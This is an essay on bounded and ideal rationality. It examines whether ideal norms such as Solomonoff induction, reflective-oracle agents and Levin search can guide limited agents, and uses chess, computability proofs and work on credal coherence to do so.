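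The demon's victims, however, get very simple logic wrong, so the example is much less persuasive for a win that takes 30 moves to prove or for a remote digit of π. Smithies grants that people don't always regard such ignorance as irrational, and he explains this by the gap between ideal and ordinary standards. His answer is reasonable, but it defends omniscience only as a standard.

### Norms that take limits into account

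Christopher Cherniak wanted norms that people could satisfy. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a minimally rational agent in his 1986 book *Minimal Rationality* does some, but not necessarily all, of what seems appropriate given her beliefs and desires, and sometimes removes some of the inconsistencies in her beliefs. Cherniak thought that people usually have better things to do than make their beliefs perfectly consistent. He still wanted some standards, because without them, calling something an agent wouldn't help us predict its behaviour.

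Kwame Anthony Appiah worried that conditions like these are too weak. An agent who fixes a few contradictions, and only on Tuesdays, would meet the consistency condition. Cherniak's theory of "feasible inferences" is stricter because it demands more of people when the structure of human memory makes the relevant information available to them. This helps, but the Tuesday example shows how easily a norm can qualify as feasible. Any chess player can follow the norm "make some sensible moves", but it won't help her choose a move.

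Thorstad (2023), in *Why bounded rationality (in epistemology)?*, argues that limits matter to rational thinking for the same reasons that they matter to rational action. Nobody can be required to lift a five-ton boulder. The time and effort an action takes also matter, since a person could walk from Oxford to London but might be irrational to do so when there is a train. Similarly, it can be irrational to do a calculation that one is able to do if it takes too much time from other things. If Magda had ten minutes for the rest of the game, she could spend five of them on the rook sacrifice, but doing so might be a bad idea.

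Bounded and ideal rationality could be two compatible kinds of assessment, or there could be only one kind of rationality, which depends on the agent's limits. Thorstad leaves both options open but prefers the second. He points out that nobody wants an extra sense of "rational action" that ignores what bodies can do. But people score physical performances against standards the performers may be unable to meet. For example, a diver who gets a 6 may have been incapable of a 7. The analogy with action is therefore a good reason to limit what we require of people, but a weaker reason to limit the standards we score them against.

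Thorstad also separates two types of ideal. Pasnau (2013), in *Epistemology Idealized*, says that philosophers used to start from the best epistemic state that humans could hope to achieve, and then describe how people ordinarily fall short of it. Thorstad calls such a state a *p-ideal*. It already allows for human limits. His alternative, which he calls a "normative standard", is a rule for judging particular beliefs or ways of thinking directly, such as "promote as much accuracy as possible". To apply it, one specifies the person's environment and the fixed features of her mind, and then works out which of her options the rule permits. (He relies on these fixed features to answer Carr's charge that norms for limited agents depend on convention or context.)

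The two types can lead to opposite verdicts. Suppose someone's memories make it 70% likely that a distant tree is a pine and 30% likely that it is a birch. If she surveys all her memories and answers "pine", she has a 70% chance of being right. If she instead draws one memory at random and answers accordingly, she will say "pine" 70% of the time, and her chance of being right is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3, or 58%. People could survey most of what they remember, so the p-ideal here might be to do so, and a single draw is about as far from that as possible. A rule that weighs accuracy against effort could still favour the single draw, if the extra 12 percentage points don't justify the effort of a full survey.

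Thorstad's second type of ideal is better suited to limited agents, since it evaluates the options they have. But a standard that allows for someone's limits isn't necessarily one they can follow. For example, he describes an approach that might require people to use the most reliable inference rule at their disposal. As in the awkward case from the chess game, Magda has that rule at her disposal but no way of knowing which one it is. The machine with 100 steps was in the same position with its 1,000 programs.

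### What a guide requires

Nostalgebraist's requirement must therefore apply to the procedure and to any choice between procedures that the norm leaves to the agent. If it applied only to the recommended act, the theories he criticises would mostly satisfy it.

Requiring the agent to be able to tell that she is complying would be too strict. Checking takes time, so Magda would have to use part of her minute on it, and checking the check would take more time. John couldn't tell that he had the wrong date, and his principle guided him anyway. Someone who applies Laplace's rule to a miscounted run of sunrises is also guided by the rule. These people need a belief about what their norm prescribes, in terms they can act on, and they can form one by working it out, even if they make a mistake.

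Understood in this way, the requirement applies to every guide more or less by definition, because an agent can't use a norm to decide what to do if she can't get from it to an act within her limits. This isn't true of a standard, because the person who applies it doesn't have to be the person it judges. The grandmaster, for example, can take all evening to analyze Magda's game. Sometimes nobody has to apply the standard at all. The regret bound for Solomonoff's mixture holds even though no computer can run the mixture.

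The same sentence can be a standard for one agent and a guide for another. In this position, "play a winning move if there is one" can guide the engine, but it is only a standard for Magda because she can't follow it.

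## Whether the best search rule can belong to the space it searches

Nostalgebraist's third step is that the search rule R is usually not a member of the search space S. Exceptions would matter because if R belonged to S, any agent that could run everything in S could also run R, and could use a theory that recommended R as a guide. A short proof from the 1960s shows that R cannot belong to S when S is the set of all computable predictors. Some other spaces do contain their own best search rule, but this has drawbacks.

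### The mixture and its regret bound

Take a pool of predictors, numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, each of which gives a probability for the next bit after any string of bits. Multiplying the probabilities that predictor i gave to the bits of a string x, one after another, gives μ_i(x), its probability for the whole string. For example, a predictor that always expects a one with probability 3/4 gives the string 110 a probability of 3/4 × 3/4 × 1/4, or 9/64. Now give each predictor a positive starting weight w(i), so that the weights add up to at most 1. The mixture is

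ξ(x) = the sum of w(i) μ_i(x) over all i,

and its probability that the next bit is a one is ξ(x1) / ξ(x). This comes to the same thing as averaging the members' predictions and, after each bit, multiplying every member's weight by the probability it gave to that bit, then rescaling.

The loss is logarithmic, as before: a predictor that gave probability q to the bit that came loses −log q, or (to base 2) 1 bit if it said 1/2 and 3 bits if it said 1/8. Because logarithms turn products into sums, predictor i's total loss on x is −log μ_i(x), and the mixture's is −log ξ(x). No term in the sum for ξ(x) is negative, so ξ(x) is at least as large as any one of them, w(i) μ_i(x). The mixture's regret against member i is therefore

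−log ξ(x) + log μ_i(x) ≤ −log w(i).

If 1,000 predictors start with equal weights, none of them can ever get more than about 10 bits ahead of the mixture.

The bound holds on every sequence, whatever produced it. Sterkenburg compares this with Hans Reichenbach's defence of induction, which was that although nobody can show in advance that induction will succeed, perhaps one can show that it will if any method does. If people can only ever use computable predictors, a mixture over all of those will do about as well as anything people could have used, even if nature is uncomputable. The bound is therefore compatible with the statistician Mark Schervish's joke that nature, as far as he knew, didn't share statisticians' computability restrictions. The difficulty is whether people can use the mixture.

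### Putnam's diagonal argument

In 1963 Hilary Putnam attacked Rudolf Carnap's inductive logic, which he saw as an attempt at a universal formal method of learning from experience. He argued that such a method should eventually detect every computable pattern and should itself be computable, and that no method can meet both conditions. In Sterkenburg's version, a predictor converges on a sequence if the probability it gives to the actual next bit tends to 1, and no computable predictor converges on every computable sequence.

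The proof takes any computable predictor p and builds a sequence to defeat it. Run p on the bits so far, and let the next bit be one to which p gave a probability of 1/2 or less. There always is one, since the two probabilities add up to 1, and if both are exactly 1/2 the next bit is 0. Repeat for ever. A computer can produce this sequence, because it can run p. But p never gives the next bit a probability above 1/2, so it doesn't converge. (If a computer can only approximate p's probabilities, it may be unable to tell whether one of them is exactly 1/2. It can still find a bit with a probability below 0.6, and that is enough.)

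The predictor p loses at least 1 bit at every step, so it loses at least n bits after n steps. A computable predictor that carries out the same construction and predicts the result with certainty loses nothing, so p's regret against it grows without limit. The mixture over all computable predictors has a regret of at most −log w(i) against each computable predictor i, so the mixture cannot be computable.

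Laplace's rule, (k + 1)/(n + 2), is simple enough to run through the construction by hand.

| Bits so far | Rule's probability of a one | Next bit | Probability the rule gave to that bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 0 | 1/3 | 1 | 1/3 |
| 01 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 010 | 2/5 | 1 | 2/5 |
| 0101 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 01010 | 3/7 | 1 | 3/7 |

The result is 0, 1, 0, 1 forever. Most people would see the pattern within ten bits, but Laplace's rule never detects it, because it only counts the ones and ignores their order. Its total loss is 11.4 bits after ten steps and about 1,005 after a thousand. That is a good score by the standards of its own pool, since the best fixed predictor for this sequence assigns probability 1/2 every time and loses 1,000 bits over the same thousand steps.

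Adding the missing pattern to the pool does not solve the problem. Suppose the new mixture gives half its weight to Laplace's rule and half to a predictor that is certain of 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on. The mixture's opening probability for a one is 1/4, so the construction begins with a 1. The added predictor gave that bit probability zero, so its weight drops to zero for good. The sequence then runs 1, 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, and from the third bit onwards it matches the added predictor's forecasts exactly.

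Putnam's argument does not depend on how p works. It applies to a mixture, to a rule that picks the single best program, and to any cleverer form of search devised later. No computable rule could deliver what R delivers over this S, so R's extravagance is not the problem here.

The argument requires that whenever p is in S, the predictor that runs p and bets everything on the less likely bit is also in S. Polynomial-time predictors meet this condition because reversing an answer takes hardly any extra time, so no polynomial-time predictor has bounded regret against all the others. Programs on the machine with exactly 100 steps per prediction don't meet it. Running a 100-step program and reversing its answer might take 102 steps, which would put the opponent outside S, so Putnam's argument doesn't show that none of the 1,000 programs could keep up with the rest. R is outside that space only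 because it takes 100,000 steps.

### Programs that may never answer

The theory of computable functions has a similar problem, which it can solve. Suppose a program could list every computable function that has an output for every whole number. Define g(n) as the nth function's output for n, plus 1. Then g is computable and has an output for every whole number, but it differs from the nth function at n, for every n, so it isn't on the list. Therefore no program can produce such a list. A program can, however, list all programs, including those that run for ever on some inputs. If g is defined the same way from this list and is program number n, the only consequence is that g runs for ever on input n.

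Ray Solomonoff's 1964 work, which Leonid Levin made rigorous a few years later, uses the same trick for prediction. The machines involved read coin flips and print bits, and they may stop printing without ever halting. For example, a machine that prints a 0 if the coin lands heads, and otherwise runs forever without printing, gives the string 0 a probability of 1/2 and the string 1 a probability of zero, so the two add up to only 1/2. A *semi-measure* ν allows for this shortfall, so ν(x0) + ν(x1) may be less than ν(x). It is *semi-computable* if a program can approximate its values from below with estimates that never fall.

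These machines generate exactly the semi-computable semi-measures. A program can list the machines, so a universal machine can use its first few coin flips to select one and then imitate it. The universal machine's semi-measure is a mixture over all the semi-computable semi-measures and is itself one of them. Solomonoff's M is an example. R now appears to be in S and to keep its regret bound.

But an agent needs predictions, and a prediction is a ratio, M(x1) / M(x). Suppose the current estimates of M(x1) and M(x) are 0.02 and 0.04, which gives 0.5. If the estimate of M(x) later rises to 0.05, the ratio falls to 0.4. If the estimate of M(x1) then rises to 0.03, the ratio rises to 0.6. The ratio can fall even though both estimates only increase, so this procedure doesn't approximate the prediction from below.

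No other procedure can approximate the predictions from below either. Jan Leike and Marcus Hutter proved this in 2015, and Sterkenburg has a shorter proof that makes a small change to Putnam's argument. Suppose that some program could approximate the predictions from below. We could use it to estimate, in parallel, the probability of another 1 after 1, after 11, after 111 and so on, until one of the estimates passes 1/2. One eventually will, because an endless run of 1s is a computable sequence and the predictor converges on all computable sequences. We then write down that run of 1s, add a 0, and repeat the process from there. The result is a computable sequence with infinitely many 0s, and just before each 0 the predictor gave a 1 a probability of more than 1/2. The predictor therefore doesn't converge on this sequence, which contradicts the fact that it converges on every computable sequence.

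The predictions are only *limit-computable*, meaning that a program can produce estimates that eventually settle on the right value but may get worse along the way. Counting every limit-computable predictor as a possible method doesn't help, because this escape "still succumbs to diagonalization" (Sterkenburg 2018, *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine*). With a device that determines whether any given program halts, one can repeat Putnam's original construction on the limit-computable predictors, and the same argument works at every higher level of the standard hierarchy of uncomputability.

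Limit computability does not seem close enough to computability for someone who wants to bet on the next bit, because she has to stop refining her estimate at some point and name a number. If she stops according to a computable rule, she is using a computable predictor, and Putnam's theorem applies to it. If her stopping rule isn't computable, it is hard to see how she could use the method. Sterkenburg adds that anyone willing to give up computability has a simpler option, the plain mixture over computable measures, which also converges on every computable sequence and has no missing probability.

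### The grain of truth

Game theorists also encountered a version of this problem. In 1993 Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer considered players who play the same game repeatedly. Each player has a prior over the others' strategies and plays the best response to it. If each player's prior gives some positive probability to the strategies the others are actually using, a condition Kalai and Lehrer called a grain of truth, the players learn to predict one another. They end up close to a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no player could gain more than a little by switching strategies.

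The condition is hard to meet because a player's best response depends on which strategies she thinks possible, and her opponent must also think that response possible. The set of strategies therefore has to contain the best responses to beliefs about that same set, much as the search space S would have to contain the best search rule R.

Small sets like this exist. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) gives an example from the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better in any one round by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate. The set contains, for every round t, the strategy "cooperate until round t or until the other player defects, and then defect forever", and the version that never defects first. Whatever weights a player puts on these strategies, one of them is a best response. But if the set also includes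 tit for tat, which copies the other player's last move, the best response is no longer in the set.

Adding the missing strategy doesn't solve this, for the same reason that adding a pattern to Laplace's pool didn't. As Meulemans and colleagues explain, if Ann's best response isn't on Bob's list, Bob can add it, but that changes his beliefs and so perhaps his own best response, which may not be on Ann's list. When she adds it, her beliefs change too, and the cycle can continue. The set therefore has to be rich enough from the start. For more than twenty years, the literature consisted mostly of small examples and impossibility theorems.

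### Reflective oracles

Leike and colleagues found a rich enough set by giving every player the same *reflective oracle*. An oracle is an imaginary device that a program can consult while it runs. The program can query whether a given machine, on a given input, outputs a 1 with probability greater than some number p. That machine may flip coins and consult the same oracle. The oracle answers yes if the probability is above p and no if it is below p. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random.

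That last provision makes the device possible. Consider a machine that queries the oracle on whether the machine will output a 1 with probability greater than 1/2, then outputs a 0 if the answer is yes and a 1 if it is no. If the oracle answers yes with probability q, the machine outputs a 1 with probability 1 − q. If q were above 1/2, this probability would be below 1/2, so the oracle would always have to answer no, and q would be 0. If q were below 1/2, the oracle would always have to answer yes, and q would be 1. Both cases are contradictory, so q must be 1/2. The machine then outputs a 1 half the time, and the oracle is allowed to give either answer.

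Putnam's construction fails in the same way. Let S be the set of all predictors that machines with the oracle can run, and suppose one of these machines is designed to defeat the mixture over S. At each step it asks the oracle whether the mixture gives the next bit a probability above 1/2 of being 1, and outputs the opposite. As long as the mixture favors one bit, the machine can output the other. But the mixture includes this machine as a hypothesis, so it converges on the machine's true probabilities, and the two can agree only at 1/2. From then on the oracle answers at random, and the machine's output is very close to fair coin flips. The mixture loses about 1 bit at each step, as does every other predictor.

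Leike and colleagues prove that the mixture over the environments these machines can produce is itself one of those environments. The agent also has to choose actions, which could reintroduce the problem, because no finite computation can tell whether two real numbers are exactly equal. Leike and colleagues solve this with a single query to the oracle. If one action is worth 0.7 and the other 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1, they define a machine that outputs a 1 with probability (0.7 − 0.5 + 1)/2, or 0.6, and ask the oracle whether this probability is more than 1/2. If the two actions are equally good, the oracle's answer may be random, but either choice is then optimal. So an agent with the oracle can follow the best policy given its beliefs, and other agents of the same kind can include that policy among their hypotheses.

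Meulemans and colleagues extend this to agents that also predict their own actions, and derive the usual bound, that the mixture's expected loss exceeds the true universe's by at most −log of the weight the mixture gave that universe. This time the mixture belongs to the class it averages over, so it is an exception to nostalgebraist's third step.

Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) point out in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* that the 2016 paper concentrated on players who don't know which game they are in, and didn't fully state or prove a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's own problem, in which the players know the game. Leike and Taylor co-wrote both papers. Wyeth and colleagues supply the proof, extend the oracle to machines with more than two possible outputs, and tighten its definition so that all its answers about a given machine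 and input depend on a single threshold.

### What the oracle costs

No computer can be a reflective oracle, but Leike and colleagues show that one of these oracles is limit-computable, by describing a program that builds it. The program lists all possible queries and looks for a table of rough answers to the first k that is consistent with running the relevant machines for k steps. It then tries to extend the table to k + 1 queries, with finer answers and one more step. If no extension is consistent, it goes back and changes an earlier answer. Each answer changes only finitely many times, so every answer eventually settles, but nobody watching the program can tell whether a given answer has settled yet. An agent that acts on the current table is an ordinary computable agent, so Putnam's construction works against its predictions.

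Meulemans and colleagues also offer a different oracle, which answers questions only about the predictions of one mixture over machines that can consult that oracle. It stays closer to Solomonoff's scheme because it leaves out the missing probability when a machine fails to halt, whereas a reflective oracle may assign it arbitrarily to either output. But all the agents must share one prior, and each must fix in advance how many queries it will make before its next output. This makes exact planning over an infinite future impossible, so the agents plan a limited number of steps ahead, to a limited accuracy, and increase both over time.

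Even with an oracle, predicting well doesn't guarantee acting well. Leike and colleagues illustrate this with matching pennies, in which one player wins if two coins show the same side and the other wins if they differ. Both players have a grain of truth, but neither knows what the game is. Each also has a *dogmatic* prior, which makes it very confident that departing from a certain routine would end its rewards for good. The first player repeats heads, heads, tails for ever, and the second always plays heads. The first wins two thirds of the rounds and could win all of them by sticking to heads, but its prior keeps it from trying, so it never collects the evidence that would change its mind. Agents that use *Thompson sampling* avoid this problem. They pick a hypothesis at random, weighted by their current beliefs, act for a while as if it were true, and then pick again. With the oracle,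 such agents approach a Nash equilibrium in every computable environment with several agents.

### Levin's universal search

Leonid Levin found a search algorithm that belongs to the space it searches and needs no oracle. It works for problems whose answers are easy to check, such as finding a factor of a large number. In 1973 he stated that every such problem has an algorithm whose running time is optimal up to a constant factor, plus a term polynomial in the input's length. According to *levins great discoveries* (2011), he did not indicate how to construct the algorithm.

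The search runs all possible programs side by side, checks anything they print, and stops as soon as one prints a correct answer. In the version that *Universal Search* (2003) uses for factoring, the first program on the list gets half the computing time, the second a quarter, the third an eighth, and so on. In the more common version, a program of l bits gets a 2^−l share of the time. This version uses a programming language in which no program is the beginning of another, so the shares add up to at most 1.

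Suppose the fastest program for the problem is 100 bits long and needs T steps. It gets a 2^−100 share of the time, so the search needs 2^100 × T steps to run it to completion, not counting the time for checking. The factor of 2^100, about 1.27 × 10^30, is the same for small numbers and enormous ones, which is why the search is optimal in the theorem's sense. But if the program would have finished in one second, the search could take three trillion times the present age of the universe. A 100-bit program is also very short, about a dozen typed characters.

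Levin's search is a program, so it is one of the programs it runs. If its code is 2,000 bits long, it spends a 2^−2,000 share of its time running a copy of itself. R is then in S, and a computer can run it. This is compatible with Putnam's result, though it appears to contradict it, because the tasks differ. Someone looking for a factor can try a thousand wrong answers and discard them while the number stays the same. A predictor has to output its guess before the next bit is revealed, and in Putnam's construction that bit depends on the guess.

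The guarantee is also much weaker than a regret bound, and it can be useless to an agent with a fixed budget. If the budget is 100 steps, a 3-bit program would get 12 steps, a 6-bit program would get one, and anything longer would get none.

Several people have tried to shrink the factor. Marcus Hutter, in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, reduced it to 5 by searching through proofs as well as programs. That factor is relative only to programs that provably solve the problem within a provable time limit, and finding the proofs adds a very large constant to the running time. *A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems* (2017) gives a simpler algorithm, but its factor grows with the square of the length of the proof, so a million-bit proof gives a factor on the order of 10^12. *The New AI* reports that a factor just above 1 is possible, but says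 that large multiplicative or additive constants may make universal search infeasible in practice.

Trevisan (2010), in *The Program-Enumeration Bottleneck in Average-Case Complexity Theory*, studied whether the slowdown could grow polynomially, instead of exponentially, with the length of the competing program. This is doubtful because it would imply that P equals NP, which hardly any complexity theorist believes. For every solvable puzzle, there is a program that just prints a solution and is only slightly longer than that solution. If the puzzle's solutions are quick to check, a universal search with a polynomial slowdown would therefore find one in polynomial time.

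### Agents with the oracle and agents without it

Nostalgebraist conceded to a commenter that the work on reflective oracles justifies the design of an AIXI-like agent that has such an oracle, though not the design of a real robot. This concedes slightly too much, because the agents playing matching pennies are optimal only relative to their own priors.

He was right to concede the main point, though. For agents that have the oracle, R is in S and they can run it, so a theory can share the limits of the agents it judges and still require them to search everything they could do. His argument therefore depends on how powerful the agents are, and it doesn't prove that theories of this type are incoherent.

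The second half of his reply is also correct. A robot with an ordinary computer can run only computable strategies, and the reflective class already contains all of those. The class also contains R, but the robot can't run R, so it is in the same position as it was with AIXI. The robot could run Levin's search, but it would then spend nearly all of its time on programs that don't work.

A theory for the robot would need a space that is closed at the robot's own level of power. The strongest version would require a rule in the space to have bounded regret against every member. Putnam's argument rules this out if the space also contains a program that runs the rule and bets against it. The remaining options are spaces too small to contain such a program and rules with a weaker guarantee than bounded regret.

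## Whether practical agents approximate the ideal

Defenders of ideal theories usually grant that nobody can follow them, but reply that good reasoners approximate the ideal and that trying to get closer to it is useful advice. *Against strong bayesianism*, a critical essay, gives this view to a fictional character, Bob. He admits that nobody can be exactly Bayesian with a finite amount of computation, but he thinks that people who try to be more like an ideal Bayesian will have better beliefs, and that most good reasoning approximates Bayesian reasoning. If Bob is right, nostalgebraist's argument is much weaker. It would hardly matter that R lies outside S if some members of S were shortened versions of R and worked well for that reason.

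Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, give the strongest form of the defence. They adopt Solomonoff's description of his theory as a "gold standard" for inductive systems, and point out that other fields have gold standards too. Quantum electrodynamics can in principle predict nearly any chemical process, but the calculations are far too long, so chemists use approximations such as Hartree-Fock. Any position of a Rubik's cube can be solved in twenty moves or fewer, though human solvers need many more. A computer would play perfect chess if it searched every line of play to the end. No computer will ever do this, but Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 by searching much smaller trees.

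Solomonoff's theory has had similar successes. The length of the shortest program that prints a string, its *Kolmogorov complexity*, is uncomputable, but an ordinary file compressor gives a rough substitute. Researchers reconstructed the evolutionary tree of 24 mammals by using compressors to measure the similarity of their DNA. Rathmanner and Hutter admit that the existing approximations to Solomonoff's predictor are infeasible, crude or limited, but they see little practical difference between an uncomputable problem and a computable one that would take impossibly long to solve.

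A gold standard can be useful for judging performance even when it doesn't show how to improve. For example, any scrambled Rubik's Cube can be solved in 20 moves or fewer, so someone who takes 60 knows that at least 40 were unnecessary, but not which ones.

### What "approximates" could mean

People who say that a good chess program approximates perfect play might mean that it mostly makes the moves a perfect player would make, that its procedure is a shortened version of the perfect one, or that it plays well *because* it is close to perfect. Bob needs the third claim to be true for "get closer" to be good advice.

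Nostalgebraist gave an example of an agent that approximates an ideal's behaviour but not its method. A very strong chess player will make much the same moves as the rule "consult all possible chess players, then weight their moves by past performance", without consulting anybody. A commenter accused him of confusing behaviour with implementation, since a neural network can approximate a function without being built anything like it. Nostalgebraist replied that the difference between the two was his point. A description of ideal behaviour can't explain why one implementation comes close to it and another doesn't. The commenter is right that the moves can be close, and that is enough for the rule to serve as a standard. But a weaker player who wants to play more like the rule can't learn from it what to practise.

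Another commenter offered a harder case. *Minimax* search lists every possible sequence of legal moves to the end of the game, then works backwards, assuming each player always picks their best move. A practical program stops after a few moves and scores the unfinished positions, for instance by counting the pieces on each side. It can also ignore moves that look hopeless. If it considers four moves at each turn and looks five turns ahead, it has 4^5 = 1,024 final positions to score, compared with about 52 million if it considered 35 moves at each turn. The practical program is a shortened version of the ideal procedure, and it plays decent chess. The ideal also seems to have helped people find the shorter version, because Claude Shannon's 1950 paper on computer chess describes both the full search and ways of cutting it short.

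### Cutting π short

Nostalgebraist's answer was that many different procedures can have the same limit and still differ greatly when someone stops them early. He illustrated this with π. The Leibniz series is

π = 4 − 4/3 + 4/5 − 4/7 + ...

*approximating pi* (2024) lists its first eleven sums and calls them bad. Ten terms give 3.0418, which is already wrong in the first decimal place. John Machin's formula from 1706 is π = 16 arctan(1/5) − 4 arctan(1/239), where arctan x = x − x³/3 + x⁵/5 − ... Two terms of each arctangent give

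16 (1/5 − 1/375) − 4 (1/239 − 1/40,955,757) = 3.1406.

These four terms come about a hundred times closer to π than Leibniz's ten. Both calculations truncate a sum that equals π exactly, so truncation alone can't explain why one of them is good. It is good because each term of arctan(1/5) is less than a twenty-fifth of the one before, while Leibniz's terms shrink very slowly.

The same thing happens in chess. Suppose three programs all use minimax, look five moves ahead, and differ only in how they score unfinished positions. The first counts pieces, the second scores every position as zero, and the third counts pieces with the sign reversed, so it counts losing its queen as a gain. If they could search to the end of every game, as the ideal player does, all three would play perfectly, because they would have no unfinished positions to score. At five moves, the first plays decently, the second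 rates most opening moves equally, and the third gives its pieces away.

The search does contribute something. If two programs evaluate positions by the same piece count, the one that looks five moves ahead will usually beat the one that looks a single move ahead, because it notices when a pawn it wants to take is defended. Shannon's ideal was a good source of design ideas. But the evidence that the design works comes from games between programs, and knowing that it would be perfect with unlimited time adds very little to that evidence.

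### Neth's dilemma

Unlike perfect search in chess, Solomonoff induction has infinitely many versions, because it gives more weight to shorter programs and a program's length depends on the programming language. In Python, a program that prints zeros for ever is shorter than one that prints ten zeros and then ones. In some odd languages the reverse is true. After ten zeros, a version based on Python therefore expects another zero, while a version based on one of those languages expects a one. The standard reply is that, with probability 1, the versions' predictions agree in the long run. Another objection is that none of the versions is computable, and the standard reply to that is that people can use computable approximations. In *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, Neth (2022) argues that nobody can give both replies.

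The convergence theorem applies to priors that assign probability zero to the same events. The versions of Solomonoff's prior meet this condition, but their computable approximations may not. This is because Putnam's construction yields, for each computable prior, a computable sequence to which that prior assigns probability zero, and the sequence can differ from prior to prior.

For example, Ruth treats every bit as a fair coin flip. Owen gives half his weight to the fair coin and half to the hypothesis that every bit is a zero. After ten zeros, Owen gives another zero a probability of 99.95%, and Ruth still gives it 50%. More zeros will never bring them to agree, because Ruth's prior gives an endless run of zeros zero probability. Before the first bit arrived, Owen already thought there was a 50% chance of a sequence on which they would disagree for ever. Neth cites a general theorem of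 this kind by Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart. If one prior gives positive probability to something to which another gives zero probability, it also gives positive probability to the two approaching maximal disagreement as they are updated on the same evidence.

One could admit only approximations that agree on what has probability zero. These approximations would converge, but they would all have to rule out some of the same computable patterns in advance, and Solomonoff's theory was supposed to make such assumptions unnecessary.

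An anonymous referee suggested to Neth that the approximations might only be tools for reporting an agent's real, uncomputable probabilities. Neth doubts that any physical agent could have uncomputable probabilities. Even if one could, it would have to act on its tool's output, so two agents with the same prior but different tools could still bet against each other forever.

The dilemma is a serious problem for anyone who regards Solomonoff's prior as a universal and objective starting point that people can use. It is a much smaller problem for a subjective Bayesian, who never expected everyone to start from the same assumptions. Approximations may still agree on the data people actually encounter, though the dilemma shows that nothing guarantees this.

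### An ideal for machine learning

Neth leaves open what counts as an approximation. Sterkenburg argues that practically anything can. He considers the view that machine learning gets closer to Solomonoff induction as it uses more computing power. He finds this empty as a description, because for any computable predictor, someone can define a universal computer and a limit on its running time such that the computer runs only that predictor within the limit. Ruth's coin flips then qualify as an approximation to Solomonoff induction, and so does any currently popular method.

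Sterkenburg thinks the advice to approximate Solomonoff's predictor is too weak to be of much use to researchers. It doesn't specify which of the infinitely many versions of the predictor to aim for, or which approximations are better in the short run. Any computable approximation also loses the one property that made the ideal attractive, its reliability on every computable sequence. The advice then amounts roughly to including as many hypotheses as possible, and he asks, "did we need all this math for that?" Adding "and favour the simple ones" doesn't help much, since every predictor favours sequences that have short descriptions in some system.

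Sterkenburg discusses a 2025 study in which Chris Mingard and colleagues gave neural networks random settings and found that the networks tend to compute functions that a standard compression method can describe briefly. They saw a similarity between this tendency and Solomonoff induction. Sterkenburg finds the result interesting but the comparison unhelpful, because he thinks the useful question is which kinds of data suit this particular bias.

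He seems to be right about the advice as it stands. He leaves open whether the ideal has inspired good methods, which depends on what particular researchers had in mind. The record is mixed. For example, Rathmanner and Hutter single out context tree weighting as an efficient approximation, but its inventors developed it to compress data.

### Getting closer to coherence

In her book *Unsettled Thoughts*, the philosopher Julia Staffel asks why it is better to be less irrational if nobody can be completely rational. Her ideal is coherence, which means having degrees of belief that obey the rules of probability. She shows that incoherent people can always shift their beliefs towards coherence in a way that is certain to make those beliefs more accurate and to reduce the amount a bookmaker could win by exploiting their incoherence.

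Suppose Dora gives rain tomorrow a probability of 0.8 and no rain a probability of 0.6. Her error can be measured by squaring the difference between each probability and the truth (1 or 0) and adding the two squares. If she will pay 0.8 for a bet that returns 1 if it rains, and 0.6 for one that returns 1 if it doesn't, she pays 1.4 and gets back 1 whether or not it rains.

| Rain | No rain | Error if it rains | Error if it stays dry | Certain loss |
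|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.34 | 0.74 | 0.20 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.32 | 0.72 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 1.62 | 0.02 | 0 |

The nearest coherent pair to Dora's is 0.6 and 0.4. If she moves straight towards it, she does better in both kinds of weather at every step, so she benefits even if she stops halfway. The pair in the last row is also perfectly coherent, but if it rains, Dora would have been much better off with her original beliefs. So "be more coherent" is safe advice only if it comes with a direction. (Konek, in *Degrees of incoherence, Dutch bookability & guidance value*, thinks that Staffel's strategy needs a small tweak to show that the shift makes beliefs better at guiding action.)

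Dora can find the direction by subtracting 0.2 from each number, but someone with beliefs about a remote digit of π can't find it so easily. If she gives each value a probability of 1/2, logical omniscience requires her to become certain of the right one. Moving halfway toward that certainty would make her more accurate, but moving halfway toward certainty in the wrong value would make her less accurate, and she has to compute the digit to know which value is right.

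Learning causes a further difficulty. *Approximate Coherentism and Luck* (2021) points out that when an incoherent person updates her beliefs in the Bayesian way, she can become more or less incoherent depending on what she happens to observe. Comparisons of how rational two such people are would then depend too much on luck. *Updating incoherent credences* (2021), by Staffel and Glauber De Bona, proposes that incoherent people should avoid any plan for updating that would increase the loss a bookmaker could force on them. For a suitable measure of distance, this is the same as avoiding plans that make them more incoherent. The condition is sensible, though a person with many connected beliefs might find it hard to check.

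Making beliefs coherent also takes time that an agent could spend on other things. Thorstad argues in *Accuracy and Coherence*, a piece for the British Society for the Philosophy of Science, that after a certain point, changes that make people's judgements more accurate often make them less coherent. If Dora has an hour to improve 20 forecasts, she might do better to look up the evidence for each than to check that they fit together. Staffel's result is consistent with this, because it guarantees that some more coherent set of beliefs is better, but not that looking for it is the best use of the hour.

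### Where the preferences are

Measuring an agent's distance from an ideal also requires knowing which of its states are its beliefs and preferences. Aronowitz, in *The Parts of an Imperfect Agent*, gives an example where this is unclear. A diner slightly prefers eggplant to Xi'an noodles. She then notices Lanzhou noodles on the menu, which she likes less than Xi'an noodles, and switches to the Xi'an noodles. Psychologists have often observed reversals like this, which appear to break the rule that adding an option nobody wants shouldn't change the ranking of the others.

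In one model, which Aronowitz adapts from Andrew Howes and colleagues, the diner has a fixed, consistent ranking of dishes but can consult it only through noisy samples. Noticing how much better Xi'an noodles are than Lanzhou noodles gives her a hint about how much she values them. Her preferences obey the rule, but her choices don't always match them.

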